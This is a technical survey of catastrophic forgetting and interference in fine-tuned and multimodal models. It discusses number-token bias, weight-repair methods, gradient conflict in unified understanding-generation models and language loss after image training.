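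Translation is a good test because part of the task is writing in the right language. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned models on sentence pairs that always had English on one side. When a model is trained this way on German–English and English–Czech, German input always comes with English output. The model has to override that association to translate German into Czech, even though its training included both languages.

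Liu and Niehues then varied how the prompt specified the language. They fine-tuned the same small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, once with ordinary instructions ("Translate the given sentence from…") and once with special language tokens. The fine-tuning data contained no Indonesian. For translation from English into Indonesian, the initial model scored 71.6 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The version trained with instructions scored 80.9, and the one trained with tokens scored 72.1. Across four directions into Indonesian, the initial model averaged 64.0, the version trained with instructions 65.3, and the one trained with tokens 60.9.

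So how the prompt identifies the task affects how much the model appears to forget, but it doesn't explain the whole loss. Even with instructions, average BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, fell from 8.0 to 6.8. With tokens, it fell to 5.2. BLEU is a useful check here because COMET can be unreliable when a model writes in the wrong language. The special tokens were also a new format for Qwen, so the two kinds of prompt differed in familiarity as well as clarity.

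The loss also grew with the amount of training. Performance on unseen pairs barely changed with 12,000 sentences per language pair, but fell severely with 1.2 million. Larger models lost less. Both patterns fit either explanation, since longer training could skew the guess further or overwrite more of what the model had learned.

### What happened when a model learned to count

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct test of the two explanations in models that take in images. They taught each model five skills in sequence: identifying bird species, counting objects, answering medical questions about images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from pictures of clocks. No stage reused data from an earlier one, and there were 107,910 training examples in total. After every stage they tested the model on eight other benchmarks, which cover subjects such as diagrams, charts, documents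 and everyday scenes.

The study covers three model families: LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL. In each case the initial model is a finished vision-language model, and the benchmarks measure image understanding. The results therefore concern abilities the model gained along with vision. They don't show what happened to the text-only ability of the original language model.

When Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights of LLaVA-OneVision, its average on the eight benchmarks fell from 0.76 to 0.63 after the counting stage, then recovered to 0.74 after the next stage, which used medical questions. Medical images teach a model little about charts or documents, so that stage probably didn't reteach the lost abilities. In another sequence, performance recovered after training on birds, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the medical data.

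Zhu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to answer everything in the style of the counting task, and they devised a probe to check. They had the model write captions for 100 images that had nothing to do with counting. At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "two". They then averaged over positions and images:

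$$\mathrm{NTB} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal{B}}\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat{y}|}\max_{v\in C}\,p\left(v \mid \hat{y}_{<j}, I\right)$$

where *C* is the set of number tokens, $\mathcal{B}$ the set of images, and *ŷ* the caption the model writes for image *I*.

During training on counting, this number-token bias rose sharply while the benchmark scores fell. Captions also began to give counts. One model wrote "There are 2 photos in the photo." Another, which had earlier described a picture as a pair of knitted boots with orange soles, now wrote that there were two boots. It still recognised boots, but it gave a count nobody had asked for. After the medical stage, the bias receded and ordinary captions returned.

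Across checkpoints and training methods, the rank correlation between number-token bias and benchmark performance was −0.84. That is strong, but checkpoints from one training run aren't independent, and many things change during training. The interventions are better evidence. Zhu and colleagues say they noticed the recovery first and formed their hypothesis afterwards. They then used the hypothesis to make a new prediction, that freezing the weights that most directly alter the choice of words would still let the model learn to count but make it forget much less.

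Those weights are in the feed-forward networks, which compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot(xW_{\text{up}})\right)$$

The gate and up matrices detect features in the input, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The down matrix writes the result into the running total from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The table shows the results of Zhu and colleagues training different parts of each model. Each cell gives the average gain on the skill just trained, followed by the change on the eight other benchmarks at the end of the sequence, both in percentage points.

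| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +29.9 / −27.4 | +31.7 / −32.0 | +17.3 / −17.5 |
| Language model only | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Feed-forward networks | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| Gate and up matrices | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |
| Attention matrices | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |

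Freezing the down matrix reduced LLaVA-OneVision's loss of old abilities from 15.7 points to 2.1, and the model still learned almost as much. Training fewer weights can't be the main reason for the smaller loss, because the gate and up matrices, which were still trained, contain about 3.8 billion of the model's 8 billion weights. Training only the attention matrices preserved the old abilities even better, but the model learned somewhat less. LLaVA-NeXT still lost around 8 points with either method, though that was far less than with full training.

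The layer experiments fit the same explanation. Most of the change in LLaVA-OneVision's output scores came from its last four or five layers. When Zhu and colleagues froze the last five of its 28 layers and trained the other 23, the model learned about as well as before and avoided much of the drop after counting. Learning without forgetting also limited the damage, as the hypothesis predicts, because it directly penalises changes in the output. But it has to run the old model too, so it processed 0.81 training examples per second, compared with 1.46 for attention alone.

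Together, these results make a good case that much of the loss after counting was a change of disposition, but they leave open how much of the rest was. With all weights trained, LLaVA-OneVision ended the five stages 27.4 points down on average, despite recovering partway through. This figure is an average over three orders of the skills, one ending with clocks and one with counting, which both teach a narrow form of answer. Some of the final loss may therefore have been reversible, but there was no later stage that could show it. Even the recovery after the medical questions stopped at 0.74. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the medical data introduced a smaller bias of their own.

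### Repairing a model after the fact

If a later round of unrelated training can restore an ability by accident, it may be possible to restore one on purpose. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, do this with no training at all. Their method needs two checkpoints, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, and starts by subtracting the first from the second:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

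They treat each matrix of differences as a mixture of a few strong patterns, which carry the new skill, and random residue from thousands of noisy training steps. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits a matrix into simple patterns and gives the strength of each. Random residue can produce patterns only up to a predictable strength, so the method removes everything below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median. It then adds the remaining patterns to the old weights:

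$$W^* = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_{s_i > \tau} s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of a pattern, *u*<sub>i</sub> and *v*<sub>i</sub> are the vectors that define it, and τ is the threshold.

Abro and Tahir tested this on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model separately on seven tasks and tested the 14 resulting models on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least three points and 30 fell by at least three. But some of the losses were very large. Training Qwen on medical questions reduced its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 93.0% to 1.1%.

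On average, the repair reversed 80.9% of a loss. It also kept 73.1% of the incidental gains and 97.3% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. It reversed 87.6% of the collapse in mathematics, the only loss of more than 40 points, bringing the score back to about 82%. The repair also restored some refusals. Qwen refused 96% of harmful requests before training on a commonsense reasoning task, 81% afterwards and 94.5% after the repair.

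Averaging the old and new weights, a cruder method, reversed 76.3% of the losses, slightly fewer than the threshold did but within the margin of error. Reversing the losses is therefore only weak evidence that the damage was random residue. The threshold was better at preserving the gains, of which averaging kept only 55.8%.

Both results show that the old and new abilities are largely compatible. Some weights between the two checkpoints support most of both, much as (3, −1) satisfied both questions in the worked example. Neither result shows that the fine-tuned model still had the lost ability, because both methods put back part of *W*<sub>base</sub>, which had that ability, and restoring *W*<sub>base</sub> completely would reverse every loss.

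*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size. The side network reads the model's internal states and adds a correction just before the output layer. A gate turns the correction on for general questions and off for questions from the fine-tuning domain. A second network produces the side network for each new model from a "fingerprint", a record of how the model's internal states differ from the initial model's on 150 general prompts.

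In the main test, Tang and colleagues developed the method on models fine-tuned for nine domains and applied it to models fine-tuned for three others, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the initial models. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the initial models' average on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score in their own domains. The published scores imply that the fine-tuned models averaged about 82% of the initial level on the general benchmarks before repair, so the method closed roughly three-fifths of the gap.

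Part of that improvement was new learning. Qwen scored 51.4 on a set of science questions before fine-tuning, 53.8 after training on legal contracts and 65.4 after the repair. A repair that only restored lost knowledge would probably not exceed the initial score by 14 points. Tang and colleagues had trained the repair on labelled general questions, including some from the training sets of the same benchmarks, so it could add new knowledge as well as restore what was lost.

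The same experiments show that a failed repair doesn't prove an ability was erased. After the contract training, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.0 to 28.1, close to the 25 that guessing would produce. The repair raised it only to 28.4. But Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned with LoRA, so switching off the adapter would restore the score to 64.0.

To show that a fine-tuned model still has an ability, a researcher has to recover it without using the old weights or examples of that ability. A new prompt that restores the old score meets that standard. Zhu and colleagues came close when they recovered an ability through medical questions, although doing so changed the weights. Fast relearning is harder to interpret, because a large model may learn many things quickly. It counts as evidence only if the model relearns the ability faster than a similar model learns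 it for the first time.

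## Interference between tasks trained together

Interference is the harm that training on one task does to another through the weights they share. Unlike forgetting, it doesn't depend on the order of training, and it can occur even if every training step includes both tasks. Rehearsal doesn't fix it, because the training data already contains examples of both.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose the two-weight model from the example of forgetting is trained on two tasks that share the input (1, 0). One requires an output of 2 and the other an output of 3. For this input the output is *w*₁, which can't be both 2 and 3. Alternating between the tasks or adding more data doesn't change this. Training that minimises the total squared error sets *w*₁ to 2.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on each task. If the second task counts ten times as much as the first, *w*₁ moves to about 2.91, which is wrong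 by about 0.91 on the first task and 0.09 on the second.

The conflict disappears once the input identifies the task. Let *x*₂, the second number in the input, be 0 for the first task and 1 for the second. The inputs are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the weights (2, 1) give exactly 2 and 3. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, write a model of this kind as *f*(*y* | *x*, *z*), where *z* encodes the task.

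Unified models nearly always have such a marker. The request usually makes clear whether the user wants a picture or a description, and many models put a special token before each image. Outright contradictions should therefore be rare. If understanding and generation still interfere, either the model has too little capacity to do both well, or suitable weights exist but training doesn't reach them in the time available.

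### Why understanding and generation might compete

One proposed cause of interference is that understanding images and generating them require different information. To tell whether a photograph contains a dog, a model needs abstract features that stay the same whatever the dog's fur looks like, but to draw a dog, it needs the details of the fur. Janus-Pro uses separate image encoders for the two tasks for this reason.

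Researchers look for competition inside the shared weights by comparing gradients. The gradient of a task's loss has one number per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. For an understanding gradient *g*<sub>u</sub> and a generation gradient *g*<sub>g</sub>, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(g_u, g_g) = \frac{g_u\cdot g_g}{\|g_u\|\,\|g_g\|}$$

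The cosine of the angle between two tasks' gradients is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Yu and colleagues call two gradients conflicting when the cosine is negative, because in that case a small gradient step for one task harms the other.

In *Uni-X*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the gradients from text with those from image–text pairs in a fully shared transformer. They subtracted the cosine between the text and image–text gradients from the cosine between gradients from two random halves of the mixed data. The difference was largest in the first and last layers and smaller in the middle. They attribute this to the ends of the network handling low-level patterns, in which images and text differ greatly, while the middle handles meaning. Image tokens were also much harder to predict from the preceding few tokens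 than English, German or Chinese text. However, a large difference doesn't require the cosine between the text and image–text gradients to be negative. The measure also compares kinds of data, which is not quite the same as comparing understanding with generation.

Uni-X has separate layers for text and image tokens at both ends and shared layers in the middle. It learned more efficiently than a fully shared model under the same training conditions, but the separate layers also add weights, so the gain may not come from reduced conflict between text and images. *Beyond Layers* (2026) locates the conflict at the positions of individual image tokens within each layer. Adjusting the model by position worked better than separating whole layers under a matched budget, but made texture somewhat worse.

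Another proposed cause is the difference in output length. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, measured its effect in Janus-Pro during DPO training on preference pairs. A Janus-Pro image has 576 tokens, while the text answers had roughly 30 to 100. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an output, so longer outputs tend to produce larger gradients. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the norm of the generation gradient was about 14 times that of the understanding gradient. With the two tasks weighted equally, understanding contributed about 7% of the two norms combined.

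The directions hardly conflicted. Over 200 small batches, their average cosine was −0.0001 and just under half the values were negative, as would be expected of two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions.

Rao and Rachuri conclude that the difference in length is the main cause of interference between the tasks, but their results support this only weakly. Training on understanding alone raised Janus-Pro's score for describing images by 0.26, from 2.49 on a scale of 0 to 6. Training on both tasks with equal weights erased the gain. If length were the main problem, giving understanding about 92% of the weight should have restored much of the gain. The three balanced versions improved by 0.01 to 0.04, at best about a sixth of the original gain, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

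Part of the trouble may be that the image training taught the model almost nothing. Its loss stayed near ln 2, the value for a model that can't tell the preferred image from the rejected one, and the images didn't improve even when the model trained on generation alone. If so, the large generation gradients were mostly noise. Rao and Rachuri used one model family, LoRA adapters and at most 288 pairs of images, so more or better image data might give a different result.

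### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Yu and colleagues proposed a direct remedy, gradient projection. If two gradients conflict, the method replaces each with the part of it that is perpendicular to the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

Projection does not alter gradients that don't conflict. It changed little in Rao and Rachuri's experiment, as expected when the gradients are already almost perpendicular.

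The linear model with the task marker shows that the cosine between two tasks' gradients describes the next step, not where training ends. Suppose training has reached the weights (2.5, 0). With half the squared error as the loss, the first task's gradient is (0.5, 0) and the second's is (−0.5, −0.5). Their cosine is −0.71, a strong conflict, yet ordinary training on the sum of the losses goes on to reach (2, 1), where both answers are perfect. Yu and colleagues write that conflict does no harm on its own. They expect damage when it coincides with a large difference in gradient length and with high curvature, meaning the loss bends so sharply that a step helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients predict.

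Projection changes the two gradients to (0.25, −0.25) and (0, −0.5), and the resulting step points more directly towards (2, 1). Without the marker, projection can give a worse result than ordinary training. If *w*₁ starts at 0, both tasks push it up until it reaches 2. Just beyond 2 the gradients are exactly opposed, so projection removes both, and training stops with the first task right and the second wrong by 1. Ordinary training would have continued to the compromise at 2.5. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that projection with two tasks stops wherever their gradients are exactly opposed, and that the method amounts to continually reweighting the tasks' losses. Yu and colleagues consider exact opposition unlikely in practice, because gradients from small batches are noisy.

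### Whether gradient conflict predicts the outcome

Many unified models are designed on the assumption that reducing gradient conflict improves the balance between understanding and generation. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, using 63 small training runs. They trained a transformer with 3.2 million weights from scratch, using all the weights for both tasks. The model works with 5 × 5 coloured grids. For generation, it reads a description of the rectangles on a grid and writes the colour of each cell. For understanding, it reads a grid and answers a question about it with a single token, such as the colour of a particular cell.

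The runs combined seven training methods with three ratios of understanding to generation data and three random seeds. The table gives each method's average results over its nine runs.

| Method | Understanding | Generation | Final cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of gradients | 63.0% | 99.8% | 0.001 |
| Losses weighted by token count | 62.2% | 60.7% | 0.000 |
| Losses weighted by learning speed (GradNorm-style) | 63.3% | 99.6% | 0.002 |
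| Gradient projection | 64.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 |
| Average gradient with a capped correction (CAGrad) | 63.6% | 99.9% | −0.003 |
| Shortest weighted average of the gradients (MGDA) | 38.9% | 100.0% | 0.123 |
| Gradients rescaled in a rotated basis (SOAP-style) | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.002 |

Jiang and colleagues scored each run by averaging its two accuracies and compared the final score with conflict measured about a quarter of the way through training. The rank correlation was −0.20 for the average size of the negative cosines, −0.15 for the overall cosine and 0.02 for the share of the network's parts with a negative cosine. All three 95% confidence intervals included zero, so none of these measures reliably predicted the final score.

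Conflict at the end of training was more strongly related to the score, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Results were better when the cosine was lower (a correlation of −0.32) and when a larger share of parts conflicted (0.34). Jiang and colleagues call such signs inconsistent, but both associate more conflict with better results. One reason may be that MGDA, in the table, had by far the best-aligned gradients but performed worst at understanding. The SOAP-style runs failed completely at generation even though their cosine looked normal.

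Other measurements tracked the final score more closely. Training loss had a correlation of −0.42 with the final score early in training and −0.93 at the end. Across checkpoints, the score also rose with effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the model's internal features use, with a correlation of 0.70. The ratio of the two gradients' lengths had a correlation of −0.65 with the score, but only because it differed in runs where generation failed. Among runs where generation succeeded, the correlation was 0.02.

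A correlation can't settle whether conflict causes harm, so Jiang and colleagues also intervened. In each part of the network they removed an adjustable fraction α of the generation gradient's component along the understanding gradient:

$$g'_g = g_g - \alpha\,(g_g\cdot\hat g_u)\,\hat g_u, \qquad \hat g_u = \frac{g_u}{\|g_u\|}$$

With α = 1, the conflict in the update fell to zero. The average score changed by 0.002, far less than the spread of 0.037 between random seeds.

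But the conflict was already tiny before the intervention, averaging 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the experiment can't show what removing a strong conflict would do. Jiang and colleagues also don't report any models trained on only one of the tasks. Without them, nobody can tell how much the two tasks harmed each other, or whether understanding stayed near 63% because the questions were hard for a model trained for 900 steps.

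A small synthetic test can refute a general rule, and the MGDA runs show that better-aligned gradients don't guarantee a better balance. It also allows dozens of complete runs with exact scoring, which few groups could do with a full-sized model. It can't show that the same measurements would fail in a model with billions of weights trained on natural images. The grid model had no language ability to protect, and it usually learned generation almost perfectly. With the plain sum, its understanding gradient ended up about 40 times as long as its generation gradient, the reverse of the imbalance in Janus-Pro. The design could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.36 or more, so weaker ones remain possible. Runs with 6.7 million weights gave similar results, but Janus-Pro is about a thousand times larger.

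### Unified models against their base models

The broadest evidence on full-sized models comes from comparing finished models. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 30 models, including 21 unified ones, on 3,000 questions about images, with subjects ranging from geometry and physics to charts, puzzles and optical illusions. It pairs each unified model with a "base" model that interprets images but doesn't produce them.

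In the main results, 17 unified models answered directly, without drawing anything first. Thirteen scored below their base model and four scored above it. The changes ranged from a loss of 7.8 points for MammothModa2 to a gain of 4.0 for MMaDA. Some of the largest losses were in charts and geometry. Show-o2 answered 45% of the chart questions correctly, compared with 78% for its base model, and MammothModa2 fell from 39% to zero in geometry. The zero may mean that the model stopped giving answers in a usable form, since a model that had lost the ability would usually still guess some answers correctly.

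The models did better on spatial questions, which include judging positions, measurements and movement, with 10 of the 17 beating their base model. This is only modest evidence of a real benefit, because most scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and with 500 questions a difference of two or three points can easily be chance. Wen and colleagues also report gains on illusions, but these were uneven. Of two illusion tasks they highlight, BAGEL scored 2% on one, compared with 6% for its base model, and both scored 18% on the other.

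Six of the seven models with both results in the main comparison scored lower overall when they produced an intermediate picture before answering. The exceptions to this decline were tasks in which a picture can be used to track a changing state. BAGEL's accuracy in mazes rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, though Ovis-U1's accuracy on sliding puzzles fell from 33.4% to 0.7%.

Wen and colleagues attribute the overall loss to interference. They rule out catastrophic forgetting because the developers trained these models on large understanding datasets at the same time as on generation. But joint training protects only the abilities its data exercise, so it doesn't rule out forgetting. If the new understanding data consist mostly of captions and everyday photographs, a model can still lose its ability in geometry, even though it trains on understanding at every step. Poorer understanding data could also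 lower the scores even if training on generation had no effect.

The choice of base model adds further doubt, because Wen and colleagues used the closest available model where no true base model existed. They compare BAGEL, a descendant of Qwen2.5, with LLaVA-OneVision, so BAGEL's gain of 2.5 points is a difference between two separately developed models. They list five of the 17 models as having started from the image-understanding model family used as the baseline. All five scored lower, by between 1.5 and 7.8 points, which is better evidence of a loss. However, the results for one of the five, JavisGPT, are identical in every category to those for an unrelated model, TokenFlow-XL, so at least one row is presumably a mistake.

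The developers of four other models froze the base model's weights, so these models' direct answers should have matched the base model's exactly. Instead, they scored 0.5 to 1.7 points lower overall. Wen and colleagues suggest causes such as different image processing and numerical precision. On charts, one of the four scored 65% compared with the base model's 86%, a difference that neither forgetting nor interference in the frozen weights can explain. Small losses in the main comparison may therefore be unrelated to training.

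### The same data with and without generation

A cleaner test would train one initial model twice on the same understanding data, once with generation added and once without. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) did this with the language model Qwen3-1.7B in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. Their models take in raw image patches without a pretrained image encoder, so all visual ability comes from the new training. They trained each joint model for 210,000 steps on about 78 million understanding examples, 159 million text-to-image examples and 26.5 million image-editing examples. The single-task models received the same amount of data for their own task.

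Wu and colleagues tried three ways of routing data through the network. The first, a dense model, sends everything through the language model's weights. The second keeps text in the language model and sends all image tokens through a new, randomly initialized branch. The third sends only the images being generated through the new branch and keeps text and the images to be interpreted in the language model, much as in BAGEL.

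| Design | Training | General questions | Reading text in images | Visual and spatial tasks | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Separate models | 67.8 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
| Dense | Joint | 68.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| Branch for all images | Separate models | 64.2 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| Branch for all images | Joint | 61.6 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
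| Branch for generated images | Joint | 69.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

The first three columns of scores measure understanding. GenEval2 checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, and HPSv3 predicts how much people would like it.

In the dense model, joint training helped understanding slightly but hurt generation. The harm was mainly to how the images looked, with HPSv3 falling from 7.05 to 5.92 while GenEval2 barely changed. Sending all images through a new branch had the opposite effect, raising GenEval2 by almost 6 points and lowering the understanding scores by between 2 and 5.

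That fall is interference in the strict sense, because the two models had the same starting point and the same understanding data, both trained in a single stage, and only one also learned to generate. So Wen and colleagues may be right that generation can harm understanding, but the dense model shows that it doesn't have to. Wu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained language weights favour understanding in the dense model, and that generation dominates when visual processing starts from scratch.

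They also found that training on each task improved features useful for the other. In the dense model, generation training made the internal features more useful for classifying objects, outlining them and estimating depth. In the model with a branch for all images, understanding training brought the features of generated images closer to those of the matching text. The two tasks can still compete for the weights that use these features, even when both tasks improve them.

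The design with a branch only for generated images had the best or nearly the best score in every column. Wu and colleagues added an image-reconstruction task to its training, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, and they report no single-task versions of it. The result shows that one model can do both jobs well at this size, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the routing. All the tests involved images, so they don't measure whether Qwen3's ability with plain text changed.

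Wu and colleagues then used this last design to train on pairs of tasks that draw on the same knowledge. Learning to draw and edit geometric diagrams raised accuracy on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, from 59.9% to 65.4%. To check whether the extra diagrams alone were responsible, they turned the same examples into exercises in describing diagrams, which raised accuracy only to 63.6%. On MathVerse, a broader mathematics test, learning to draw raised the score by 3 points, while learning to describe lowered it by 1. Training both to write an icon's code from its picture and to produce the picture from the code improved the first task by 1.1 points and the second by 6.3.

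Such transfer doesn't happen automatically in existing models. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught unified models new facts, or replaced old ones, through either understanding or generation alone, and often saw little effect on the other task. Two tasks can therefore share a model without much improving or harming each other.

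### Different attention for different tasks

How models distribute their attention may also explain why separate branches help. *AIA* (2025) measures, layer by layer, how much attention image positions give to text when a model generates a picture, and how much attention the image receives when the model answers a question. It compares models ranging from Emu3, which shares everything, through Janus-Pro, to BAGEL, which shares the least.

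In all of these models, the two curves were negatively correlated. Layers that combined text and image strongly for one task tended to do so weakly for the other. More separation left this pattern in place but brought each task's curve closer to that of a strong specialist, Qwen3-VL-8B for understanding and HunyuanImage-3.0 for generation. Emu3 was the exception and resembled neither. According to *AIA*, separating the architecture doesn't remove the conflict, but it lets each task behave more as it would in its own model.

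The measurements support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Different attention patterns aren't harmful in themselves. A model can reasonably use information about its task to process the input differently, as the linear model did with its marker. HunyuanImage-3.0 is also an imperfect reference, because its developers trained it as a unified model.

*AIA* then tests whether the patterns matter by adding a penalty that pulls each layer's attention towards the specialist's level, without separating any weights. Both Emu3 and Janus-Pro improved at understanding and generation. In Wen and colleagues' independent comparison, the modified Janus-Pro scored 28.7% and the original 27.4%. That difference is smaller than the largest deviation among the models with frozen weights, and the modified version was also trained on additional data.

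## What happens to language ability when images or sound are added

The comparisons between unified models and their base models mostly used questions about images, so they don't establish whether a model still handles plain text as well after being trained on images or sound. Researchers can test this by running the same language benchmarks on the multimodal model and the language model it was built from. The published results range from near-total collapse on some tasks to no measurable change.

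### Early evidence from 2023

The best-known collapse in language ability happened in a robotics model that is now obsolete. In *PaLM-E* (2023), Google researchers attached image encoders to PaLM, a language model, and trained the combination on captions, questions about images and robot tasks. They did this at three sizes and compared each result with the original PaLM on 21 text benchmarks. The model writes its own answer in four of these and mostly chooses from a fixed set in the other 17.

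| PaLM's size | Written answers | Relative change | Chosen answers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32.4 → 4.1 | −87.3% | 64.7 → 55.0 | −15.0% |
| 62 billion | 47.8 → 18.4 | −61.6% | 72.3 → 69.2 | −4.3% |
| 540 billion | 53.8 → 51.7 | −3.8% | 78.2 → 78.5 | +0.4% |

The often-quoted loss of 87% therefore applies only to the smallest model, and only to written answers. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, that model's score fell from 57.8% to 1.4%, while the largest model's score rose slightly.

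The percentage drops are smaller on tasks where the model chooses an answer, partly because it can get some answers right by guessing. Each question in the Winogrande benchmark has two possible answers, so random guessing scores about 50%. The smallest model fell from 68.3% to 55.3%, a relative drop of 19%, but it lost about 71% of its margin over guessing.

It is unclear how much of the collapse was due to lost knowledge. Three of the four written tests count an answer only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a model that had learned to answer in a different style would fail them even if it had retained the facts. Plain text made up only 0.5% of the training mixture, so training did little to preserve the model's old way of writing. Model size may not fully explain the pattern either, since the smallest model also had a much smaller image encoder than the other two.

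Other versions, trained with PaLM's weights frozen, scored exactly the same as PaLM on text. But the smallest of them did worse with images, scoring 70.3 on a standard set of questions about photographs, compared with 76.2 when all the weights were trained.

Another early study, *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023), measured how well vision-language models classify images, rather than their language ability. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* nevertheless cites it as evidence that language models forget when they learn to see. In the study's test, called EMT, the model picks the name of the object in a picture from a list, and GPT-3.5 judges the answer. The baseline is the model's own image encoder, used as a classifier without the language model. LLaVA-7B named 56.7% of the pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories,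 while its encoder scored 95.4%. On miniImagenet, which has 100 categories, the scores were 14.1% and 78.9%.

LLaVA's encoder can't have forgotten anything, because its weights stay frozen. The lowest scores in the study came from LENS, which connects vision modules to a frozen language model with no multimodal training. So the gap mostly reflects how much of the encoder's information reaches the answer, and in what form. The scores also depend on the grading method. When Zhai and colleagues matched each answer to the most similar label, LLaVA-7B's score on miniImagenet doubled to 28.4%.

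They then fine-tuned LLaVA on one image dataset at a time. After training on handwritten digits, it answered a question about a picture of an aeroplane with "The airplane is 8." A version trained on the ten CIFAR-10 categories called French bulldogs "dog" 95% of the time. Like the model that counted boots after learning to count, these models could still recognise much of what they saw, but their answers followed their latest training. These results don't show whether their ability with plain text changed.

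### One recipe on nine language models

LLaVA is better suited to studying language, because researchers can apply its recipe to different language models and keep everything else the same. In *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024) did this with nine models of 160 million to 7 billion weights. They tested each model on Lambada and four multiple-choice benchmarks before and after training it on the LLaVA 1.5 data. Overall, five models got worse and four got better.

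Most of the loss was on Lambada, where the nine models' scores fell by an average of 5.3 points, while their multiple-choice scores rose by an average of 0.15. This matches the pattern in PaLM-E, although Lambada is the only benchmark here that requires a written answer. It is also the test most like pretraining, since the model only has to continue a passage. A model recently trained to give short answers about pictures may be less likely to continue a story, even if it still can.

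Srivastava and colleagues conclude that larger models typically forget less, but their results for the Pythia family only partly support this. The drop in Lambada score shrank from 12.0 points at 160 million weights to 5.0 at 1 billion, then grew to 9.2 at 2.8 billion.

They also conclude that a model already trained to follow instructions forgets less. An instruction-tuned Pythia with 1.4 billion weights gained 1.0 point on Lambada, while the ordinary version lost 8.1. But the tuned version may have lost less because it started with weaker language ability. The published figures imply that its overall language score was about 40 before training on images, compared with about 48 for the ordinary version. The study's other pair showed the opposite pattern on Lambada. LLaMA 2 gained 0.4 points, while Vicuna, its instruction-tuned descendant, lost 2.0.

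### Mathematics down, common sense up

Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, compared finished LLaVA models with the language models they were built from. They took the language weights out of each LLaVA model and tested them on text alone. The table gives percentage accuracy for the two versions of LLaVA 1.6.

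| Benchmark | Mistral | After LLaVA training | Vicuna | After LLaVA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 66.0 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 57.8 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.8 | 72.2 | 59.9 | 69.6 |
| Winogrande | 73.7 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.3 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| RACE-H | 46.1 | 44.6 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.6 | 31.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.5 | 32.8 | 20.1 | 16.8 |

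Mistral got worse on seven of the eight benchmarks, while Vicuna improved on six. Both got worse at mathematics and improved on CommonsenseQA. The older LLaVA 1.5, also built on Vicuna, had similar results to the newer version, so the choice of language model mattered more than the differences between the two training sets. Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that stronger language models may lose more. Mistral was stronger than Vicuna on every benchmark, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

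*Locate-then-Merge* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3 and Mistral. Both models scored lower on most language benchmarks after training on images, with especially large drops on GSM8K and a set of difficult science questions. Mistral's score on CommonsenseQA was again an exception.

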